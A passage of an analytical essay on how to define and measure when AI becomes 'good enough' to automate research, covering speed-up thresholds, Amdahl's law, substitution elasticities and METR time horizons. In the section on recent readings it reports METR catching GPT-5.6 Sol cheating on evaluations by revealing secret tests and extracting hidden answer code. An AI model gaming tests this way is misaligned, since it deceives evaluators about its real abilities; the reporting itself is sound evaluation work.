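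"Full automation" in the third row is Cotra's label for a threshold she set in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The leading company at the time reaches it if dismissing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. With an output of 80, progress slows by 20%, so the company qualifies. Cotra admits that the 25% figure is arbitrary, and the name is misleading, since the company could still lose nearly a quarter of its progress. In her description of such a company, people still set broad goals that would take a team years, such as finding training methods that need less data, and thousands of agents run the experiments.

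About a month later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, she returned to the forecast in Planned Obsolescence and described full automation as AIs doing all the work of having research ideas and carrying them out, with no humans necessary. That definition is much stricter than a 25% loss. She gave both definitions a 10% chance of being met by the end of 2026, so it isn't clear which one she meant to forecast.

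Cotra places her 25% line somewhat beyond parity, but meeting it doesn't guarantee parity. Suppose a company's research is limited by its supply of chips for experiments, and either people or AIs alone could keep the chips almost fully occupied. Output might fall from 100 to 80 without people and to 90 without AIs. The company would then satisfy her definition of full automation even though the people still mattered more than the AIs. To rule this out, the definition would have to take into account output without AIs as well as output without people.

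In January, Cotra wrote that if a company dismissed its technical staff, progress would "basically grind to a halt". In the later post where she named the milestones, she still thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy and that teams of agents left alone would get catastrophically stuck within weeks, but she was much less sure. Agents could already run for a long time, direct other agents and leave notes for one another, and tens of thousands of them writing dreadful code might advance the field a little over some years. She wouldn't have been shocked to learn that adequacy had already arrived, and she expected it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years. Supremacy might follow a year later, because parity would in effect give AI research millions of researchers instead of thousands. Counting from 2026, that puts parity around 2030 and supremacy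 around 2031. These are one person's best guesses, and each depends on the one before.

The milestones also depend on which activities count as part of the sector. Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which includes chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power stations. She expects production to be automated later, once AI systems have learned to control robots and run factories. Until then, a company whose AIs could do research without any people would still need people to supply its electricity.

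Nobody is likely to notice when adequacy arrives. To test for it, a company would have to hand all its research over to machines that produce 2 points of output, compared with the 100 it produces now, and keep its researchers away long enough to distinguish 2 from 0. If progress is as slow as Cotra imagines, that could take years, during which competitors would move far ahead. She concludes that no one would bother. The loss of output shrinks as the machines improve, to 55 points at parity, 20 at full automation and nothing at supremacy, so companies will be most willing to run the test when they already know the result.

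A partial experiment is more realistic. A company could give one project to agents alone for a month and compare the result with that of an ordinary team. The agents would still be using goals, software and data that people had recently prepared, and the shorter the trial, the more its result would depend on that preparation. A company could also pass dishonestly by dismissing its own researchers but continuing to buy training data from contractors and read other laboratories' papers. People outside the company would then still be doing part of its research.

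Still, removal thresholds are harder to game than a list of tasks, because they count the whole output and the company can't choose which parts matter. A missing ability matters only to the extent that output falls when no human supplies it, so a system may lack hearing or good manners and still reach parity in AI research. Cotra's forecasts reflect this difference. In January she gave a 10% chance to full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and only 5% to a TED-AI, which would have to outdo the leading expert in every domain. She thought a TED-AI would most likely be built with the help of automated AI research, so the system with gaps would come first.

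The AI Futures Project moved towards this kind of test in an early 2026 update. It restated its definition of an automated coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up using AI for coding, which is parity applied to coding alone. Managers can judge whether their company has reached that point without dismissing anyone, though their opinion of what the company would do is weaker evidence than seeing what it does.

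### By speed-up

Dividing a company's output with AIs by its output without them, both given in the table, shows how much AI speeds it up. Forecasters call this ratio uplift. The company in the first row produces 100 with AIs and 40 without, so its uplift is 2.5. The company at parity has the same uplift, although its AIs could produce 45 on their own, compared with 2 for the first company's AIs. A threshold set at an uplift of two would treat these companies alike, even though the first would produce almost nothing without its staff. In the third row, uplift reaches 6.7.

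Several forecasters would prefer to measure uplift if they could. Kokotajlo says he would much rather extrapolate the uplift in coding than time horizons, "if only we had the data". With a good study every six months, he thinks, one could predict when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. METR, in its critique of the AI Futures Project's model, likewise argues that even rough estimates of uplift would be a better guide to the date of automation than time horizons are.

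The companies that build the most capable models use speed-ups as thresholds in their safety frameworks, which they revise often and which commit them to adding safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. In its 2025 editions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were additional computing power. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

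OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model would reach the "Critical" threshold if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the faster pace lasted several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two thresholds. One was that AI had already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, though the framework did not quantify "substantially". The other was that AI could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost.

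All three companies therefore combined a speed-up with a description of the work covered. A speed-up only becomes visible after it has happened, so a company whose threshold is several months of fivefold progress cannot act on it until those months have passed. Descriptions such as "superhuman research scientist" are meant to give an earlier warning, but they bring back the problem of deciding which tasks to test.

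In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. That statement would still be true if AI had made the company's research 1.8 times as fast, or twice as fast for a month. It would also be true if progress had doubled but Anthropic could not show that AI was the reason.

Showing how much AI has sped up a company's research is difficult because the company changes many things at once. Suppose that its models gained 10 points on some index last year and 20 this year, while it tripled its computing power and increased its research staff by half. If the extra chips and staff would have produced a gain of 16 points without help from AI, then AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.25 times. If they would have produced 12, the speed-up is 1.67 times. The company can measure its models' actual gains, but it can't observe what they would have been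 without AI, because there is no second copy of the company working without it.

Kokotajlo ran into a similar problem with public data. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, perhaps because each doubling is easier than the one before. If so, growth should keep accelerating whether or not AI does any of the research. But progress also accelerated on other benchmarks, where he didn't expect this pattern, and in 2024 companies began to use much more computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with a score. In the AI Futures Project's account of the model, he leaned towards reinforcement learning as the explanation. If he is right, the faster growth should have faded once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing for training and could no longer expand so quickly. Both explanations fit the curve up to that point, and neither requires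 AI to have done any research, so a company that looked only at the curve might have credited AI with an acceleration that came from extra computing.

Researchers can separate these causes for small pieces of work by randomly assigning tasks to engineers with and without AI and comparing how long they take. Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but unreliable. The AI Futures Project mentions a survey at Anthropic in which researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, and a METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much it helped. Even an accurate figure for single tasks doesn't give the speed-up of the whole company, because engineers who finish their code in half the time may still have to wait in the same queue to run experiments.

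Speeding up research also does not speed up progress by the same amount. In their earlier model for AI 2027, the forecasters unintentionally assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would permanently improve twice as fast. In practice, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so twice the effort yields less than twice the progress. Correcting this assumption, and lowering the estimates of how much AI would help before it could automate coding, added about two years to their forecast. Anyone defining a threshold therefore has to specify whether it refers to the speed of research or the speed of progress. AI could double the rate at which a company completes experiments, meeting a threshold for uplift, while the company's models improved only slightly faster than before.

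Companies can influence the result through their choice of baseline. Progress twice as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024 may be no faster than last year's, and a company may choose whichever benchmarks moved least. Companies also have conflicting incentives, because a large speed-up impresses investors but may oblige the company to adopt expensive safeguards. Outsiders could check a company's claim against indirect evidence, such as whether its research spending is shifting from salaries to computing, or how its researchers divide their time. This evidence would not establish the size of the speed-up, but a claim that overstated or understated it would be hard to reconcile with the evidence.

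Speed-up thresholds are the most tolerant of gaps in a system's abilities. A system that only writes code could double the pace of a laboratory that spends most of its time coding, and so could a good chip, which has no abilities in the relevant sense. This tolerance is useful for safety policy, since fast progress may be dangerous whatever produces it, but it makes the threshold too loose for deciding whether a system is good enough to do most of a researcher's work.

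### Choosing a line for "good enough"

Parity comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "good enough". Adequacy is too low a threshold, because a system that produces 2 units of output where people and machines together produce 100 isn't doing most of the work. Supremacy is stricter than necessary, since it leaves people with nothing useful to add. At parity, machines contribute more than people, but people still supply what the machines lack. The later version of the AI Futures Project's automated coder applies this threshold to programming, and one could also apply it to chemistry or economics.

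Judging parity still requires an estimate of what people and AIs could each produce alone. For a whole field, that estimate can only come from smaller trials. A laboratory could give similar projects to people without AI and to AIs without people, judge the results without knowing which group produced them, and state in advance how long the trial will last. The length matters because a good-enough system is most likely to fall short in retaining what it learns. Such a system might keep up with the staff for a week but fall behind by the third month, and a short trial would miss the difference.

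## When a missing ability limits the whole project

Much of the enthusiasm for good enough AGI rests on an argument that treats the missing abilities as a minor problem:

Premise 1: Research and software development divide into separate tasks.

Premise 2: An AI system with some missing abilities can do most of these tasks.

Conclusion: Most of the benefit will arrive before the last abilities do.

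Both premises are reasonable, although Cotra's doubts about splitting up a six-month software project count against the first. But the conclusion needs a third premise, that the benefit rises in proportion to the share of tasks the system can do.

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days for a study, and a system can do 90 days' worth of that work almost instantly. The study then takes 10 days, and if the system later learns to do nine of those, it takes one. The early system saves most of the time per study, 90 days compared with 9 for the later abilities. But the laboratory's output rises from one study every 100 days to ten and then to a hundred, so 90 of the 99 extra studies depend on the later abilities. A patient waiting for one particular answer therefore gets most of the benefit early, but science as a whole can't go a hundred times faster until the system has the later abilities.

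### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, under the name of Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it speeds up:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

In this formula, *f* is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share that speeds up (*f*) | Speed-up of that share (*s*) | Overall speed-up |
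|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3 |
| 90% | unlimited | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 |
| 50% | unlimited | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |

In the first row, the work that the system can't do used to take a tenth of the time and now takes more than half of it. Making the system ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up to 9.2, and so would extending it from 90% to 99% of the work. After that, making the system even faster could never raise the overall speed-up past 10 if it still did only 90% of the work, but could bring it close to 100 if it did 99%.

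The law measures work by time, not by the number of tasks. If a system can do nine tasks out of ten, but the tenth takes as long as the other nine together, *f* is only 0.5. Time spent waiting for a delivery or a permit also counts.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields. He guesses that insight and routine labour make up 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, so AI could make it about ten times as fast. For commercial aviation, he estimates that AI can address 30% of what holds the field back, which would make it at most 1.4 times as fast, because people still have to build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace the fleets. These percentages are rough, and he accepts that very capable AI might change them, but the contrast between the two fields is more believable than either number.

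### How well one task can make up for another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but researchers can usually substitute some of one kind for another. For example, a chemist who is short of laboratory time can think harder about which experiments to run instead of trying them all.

Economists describe this freedom with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because a spare left shoe is useless, and very high for two brands of the same bolt.

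A production function with constant elasticity of substitution turns this into arithmetic. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts *x* and *y*:

Output = (½*x*^ρ + ½*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let *x* be the amount of code written and *y* the amount of deciding what to try next. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then keeps increasing *x*, while *y* stays at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with *x* = 100 | Output with *x* = 10,000 | Output with *x* unlimited |
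|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, the neglected task limits output, however much the other task improves. At 0.5, for example, the formula reduces to 2 ÷ (1/*x* + 1/*y*), so if *y* stays at 1, output approaches 2 as *x* grows. At an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes ((√*x* + √*y*)/2)², which keeps growing as long as *x* does. At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use √(*xy*) instead.

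How much AI speeds up research therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, sets this elasticity at 1. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of spending on research and development. A hundred times as much thinking then yields about 25 times as much research effort. If we keep the same weights but lower the elasticity to 0.5, the same hundredfold increase in thinking yields only 3.3 times as much.

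The same choice can be hidden in a model's formula. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) divide research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments, and testing) and multiply their productivities. They correctly warn that a bottleneck at any stage lowers the result, but multiplication also means that a hundredfold improvement in design alone makes science a hundred times as productive. Their formula has no ceiling like those in the first two rows of the table.

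Historical evidence for the economy as a whole favours an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks in such an economy "weak links", since total output depends mainly on whichever task is scarcest. They note that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computing has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, near the bottom of the range in the studies they cite. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Research might differ from the rest of the economy, so it needs its own evidence.

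### Jones's model of research and development

The most direct treatment of research is *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025). (The Jones of Jones and Tonetti is Charles Jones, a different economist.) His model describes a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on people and machines so as to make progress as fast as possible. Machines include microscopes, telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it delivers more per dollar than a person would.

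How fast that is depends on the share of tasks that machines can do (breadth), how productive machines are at those tasks (quality), and the elasticity between tasks. The model is useful for judging partial generality because it separates breadth from quality. For example, an AI gains quality by getting much better at proving theorems and breadth by learning to run a laboratory meeting.

In his main examples, Jones sets the elasticity at 0.5. Machines start with half the tasks and a third of the budget.

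| Change | Rate of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| Only AI does so, and AI does half of the machines' tasks | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

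When machines are infinitely productive, only the work left to people limits progress. The multiple is then 1 ÷ (*r* × *w*)², where *r* is the share of their former tasks that people still do and *w* is the share of the budget that used to pay for people, here two thirds. The multiple is 225 if people keep a tenth of their tasks (*r* × *w* = 0.067) and 4 if they keep three quarters (*r* × *w* = 0.5).

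Jones then finds that AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks before progress could become ten times as fast, however good it was at the tasks it could do. If it took over 60%, it would have to be about a hundred times as productive as today's machines, and at 80%, about ten times. His main result is that breadth matters more than extreme ability at a narrow set of tasks. He applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic. If those geniuses can't do more than half of what human researchers do, they won't speed up research tenfold.

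In the model, a system that lacks a fifth of researchers' abilities could still transform a field, which is partly good news for good enough AGI. However, 225 is an upper limit, reached only if telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive along with the AI. The starting shares are illustrative, and the multiples describe only the initial jump. Later discoveries may be harder to make.

The elasticity has better support. Jones and his colleague Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a value of about 0.5 in the median field. But they compared teams of different people, and nobody knows whether replacing people with machines follows the same pattern. Jones also points out that a regression his computer finishes in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better as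 a result.

### Moving people, changing the work and buying help

When AI takes over the coding, laboratories can move their programmers to the remaining work, which the two-task example ignored. Suppose that code is unlimited and everyone who used to write it now helps decide what to try. The amount of deciding doubles, and at an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 4 instead of 2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a general formula for AI research, assuming that staff and the AI's computing power are both assigned to the tasks where they help most. With unlimited AI labour, a fixed staff can produce at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times its output without AI, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do 90% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the output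 without AI. As the elasticity approaches zero, the ceiling falls to 10 times, which is the limit under Amdahl's law.

AI labour is limited, though, because every copy of a model needs chips to run on. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula for limited AI labour, measured in equivalent researchers. The elasticity is 0.5, and the staff alone would produce an output of 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI equal to 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff | 1,000 times the staff | Unlimited |
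|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

In the top row, adding AI labour soon stops helping. In the first column of results, going from 90% to 99% of tasks achieves nothing, because the company doesn't have enough AI labour to spread over the extra tasks. Tadepalli concludes that neither breadth nor efficiency can replace the other. Running more copies of a system doesn't supply an ability it lacks, and Tadepalli also objects to simpler models in which enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. In such models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

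Laboratories can also change how they do the work. Jones and Tonetti treat tilling the soil as a task that has always existed. Farmers did it first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, which doesn't dig the way a farmhand does. Similarly, an AI that can't learn the habits of a particular laboratory might do well in one that writes down every procedure. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to benefit science only after such reorganisation, which takes time and money.

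Reorganisation raises *f*, so a calculation that holds *f* fixed will be too pessimistic in the long run. History supports this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had automated no new tasks in that time, even with its existing machines improving as they did. They call one step "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated in which year. If the figure is even roughly right, most of the gains came from extending machines to new tasks, which took more than seventy years.

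The forecasts diverge mainly over how quickly *f* will rise from now on. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Charles Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing at 13% a year by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen earlier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as data accumulate. Under some conditions they eventually take over every task, even when the tasks can't easily replace one another. This result is less reassuring for research. Agrawal and colleagues think scientists need judgement most where data are sparse, and a machine that learns from accumulated data would improve most slowly there.

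Reorganising work can also create new tasks for people. If AI does 90% of a project instantly, but people need 5% of the project's original time to check the results, the project still takes 15% of its original time. The speed-up is then 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, instead of 10.

A laboratory can also buy what its AI lacks, such as transcripts for a system that can't hear or an outside laboratory's help with handling test tubes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) repeats a definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo that helps to distinguish a real limit from a nuisance. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without bound. By this definition, hearing isn't a bottleneck in the battery study described earlier, because transcripts are enough. Synthesising the material is a bottleneck,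 at least until simulations are good enough to replace it. Paying a contractor to do the synthesis helps a single laboratory, but if every laboratory does the same, the contractors become the bottleneck.

The easiest way to work around a missing ability is to choose projects that don't need it. A department whose AI is good at theory and poor at fieldwork can do more theory. It will publish more papers and count this as a sharp rise in productivity, but the questions that needed fieldwork will remain unanswered.

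### Experiments, time and judgement

Some inputs are much harder to buy or avoid. A drug trial that follows patients for two years can't finish sooner. Duraisamy imagines an AI that designs promising drug candidates in hours, but synthesizing them and testing them on animals and people still takes years. Better candidates would mean fewer failed trials, but each successful trial would take as long as before.

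In AI research, the equivalent of a trial is a training run, and it isn't clear how far careful thought can replace one. A researcher with more time to think can design better experiments or learn from small ones. But eventually somebody has to test an idea at a realistic scale, which requires a lot of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing and researchers substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough that computing wouldn't hold back AI researchers that were entirely software.

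Whitfill and Wu then used experiments as the input instead of raw computing power. As the best models grew, the cost of an experiment at close to full scale rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore suggest either almost no bottleneck or an almost complete one, depending on what counts as an input. Whitfill and Wu interpret the results cautiously.

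Their data are also weak because they had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing each company used for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, though the two figures may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticities if the true ratio had stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

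The argument from judgement is harder to assess. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to stay scarce for about ten years, but acknowledge that this is an assumption of their model. Unlike the length of a two-year trial, the need for human judgement isn't fixed by physics or medicine. If AI acquires judgement, this bottleneck disappears, but the slow trials remain.

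### What would settle it

Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the three quantities in his model separately for each field. Researchers would list the field's tasks, compare what AI and people produce per dollar at each one, and then vary the inputs to see how much the final result changes. His partial example is PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The work is divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks, of which the best system at the time completed 21%. This score roughly estimates the share of tasks AI can do, but an average treats all tasks as equally dispensable, even though a single failed step can make a replication fail.

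The elasticity is the hardest to measure, and a trial that only doubles AI labour won't be enough. With two equally important inputs and staff who stay in their jobs, doubling AI labour alone raises output 1.33 times if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.46 times if it is 2. Ordinary differences between laboratories would hide that gap. With ten times as much AI labour, the figures are 1.8 and 4.3, which a trial of reasonable size could tell apart. A second group of laboratories should get ten times as much AI labour and ten times as many experiments. If the group given only more AI labour barely improves and the second group does very well, experiments are the bottleneck.

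Companies could release much of the other evidence without running any trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on the share of technical advances that AI produced and on spending for experiments, for running AI models for research, and for staff, with researchers listed separately from engineers. They found no public data on how much computing goes to running models for research.

They also explain why an early acceleration can mislead. AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than others, causing what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose that two necessary processes each use 50 units of computing. If AI cuts one of them to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55, making the whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold cut to the same process brings the total to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. Somebody who extrapolated from the first improvement would expect far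 too much from the second. The figures to watch are therefore the computing used by the part that AI isn't improving and the hours that people still spend on it. Programming is a good example to study, because coding has changed faster than the rest of a programmer's job.

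## How far programming is automated

Programming suits an uneven and unreliable system better than most other skilled work does, because programmers can test the result and easily throw away a failed attempt. Unlike a surgeon, who gets one attempt at an operation, a coding agent can try the same repair on five copies of a program, and customers never see the failed attempts.

### Cheap attempts and good tests

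Suppose that a system fixes a certain kind of fault half the time. If its attempts are independent, five in a row all fail with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. For a success rate of *p* and *n* attempts:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
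| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |

Even a system that usually fails can be useful if running it many times is practical. But the table's figures depend on having a reliable test to identify the attempt that worked. Without one, the programmer has five programs, about half of them wrong, and choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 50%.

A mediocre test does more harm when the system is weak. Suppose the test passes every correct program but also one wrong program in ten. If the system writes a correct program half the time, 91% of the programs that pass are correct. If it does so 5% of the time, only 34% are, and making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion.

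How much retrying helps also depends on whether the attempts are independent. A system that always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the other half gains nothing from retrying, even though it has the same average success rate as a system that solves each task half the time. Real systems presumably fall in between. A model that misreads an ambiguous request once will probably misread it the same way when it retries.

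Much of programming consists of checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a test can judge reliably and with little effort. For example, it is easy to check whether a program compiles and how fast it runs. It is much harder to test whether programmers will be able to understand and extend it next year, so retries help less with that part of the job.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure of how much programming a system can do alone is its time horizon. METR has skilled people attempt a set of software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon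 measures human working time, not how long the model can keep running.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness:

Success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

In February 2026, METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. (METR later lowered the first figure to about 12 hours.) Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.53, a very shallow curve. On the same curve, the horizon falls to 14 minutes at 90% success and nine seconds at 99%, though the last figure is not meant literally because the curve is only an approximation. The two published horizons are so far apart because human time predicts a model's success poorly. Of two tasks that each take a person three hours, a model may do one easily and be unable to do the other. If human time were a perfect predictor, the curve would drop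 vertically and the 50% and 80% horizons would be the same.

A company that can check results with automated tests and retry may be able to rely on the 50% horizon, but one that has to accept the first answer needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

### What the latest readings can bear

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

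| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The usual rule, which counts shortcuts as failures, seems right for judging whether a system can do the work, since an employer can't use a program that only copies the answer key. However, a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Discarding the attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends past five working years. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the general trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI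 had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Horizons are uncertain even for models that don't cheat. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also treats the times humans take on tasks as exact, although some are based on very few people and others are guesses because nobody finished the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and that counting the failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this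 analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, and the published data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

These errors have a relatively small effect on forecasts. If horizons double every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves a predicted date by about five months. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as a success rather than a failure moves it by at least 20 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree over whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or 125 years, a difference that moves the date by two and a half years.

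A steady doubling of time horizons also doesn't imply steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth among its successors came from the easier gains below 30 minutes.

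METR's newest results date from 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as both rapidly improving and harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

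In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work with METR's chart and finds that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work than on the benchmark. Between June and October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to how the benchmark's tasks are selected, because a benchmark that grades answers mechanically has to leave out messier tasks. His comparison contains little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

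### When the tests are wrong

Two of the best-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, give a model a real problem from a software project and then run tests on its solution. Audits have found faulty tests in both. A faulty test can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, for instance because it requires a detail that isn't in the problem description.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, ten of which have tests that reject correct work. A perfect programmer who hadn't seen the tests would score about 90. A model that scored 96 would have passed at least six of the faulty problems, perhaps because the published solutions were in its training data or because it had found the tests. A score above 90 is therefore a reason for suspicion. The faulty tests also distort comparisons more as models improve. For a model without access to the solutions or tests, they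 account for a fifth of the failures at a score of 50 and two thirds at a score of 85.

A rule that a system is good enough for programming once it scores 95% could therefore exclude every honest system and admit a dishonest one. Tests that accept wrong solutions cause the opposite error by letting weak systems through. Anyone setting such a threshold would first need to find out what score a flawless programmer could get, then read a sample of the passing solutions. This is slow work for experts, which removes part of the appeal of an automatic score.

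### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Large projects give better evidence of what these systems can do in practice, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need a year to translate it, working on nothing else.

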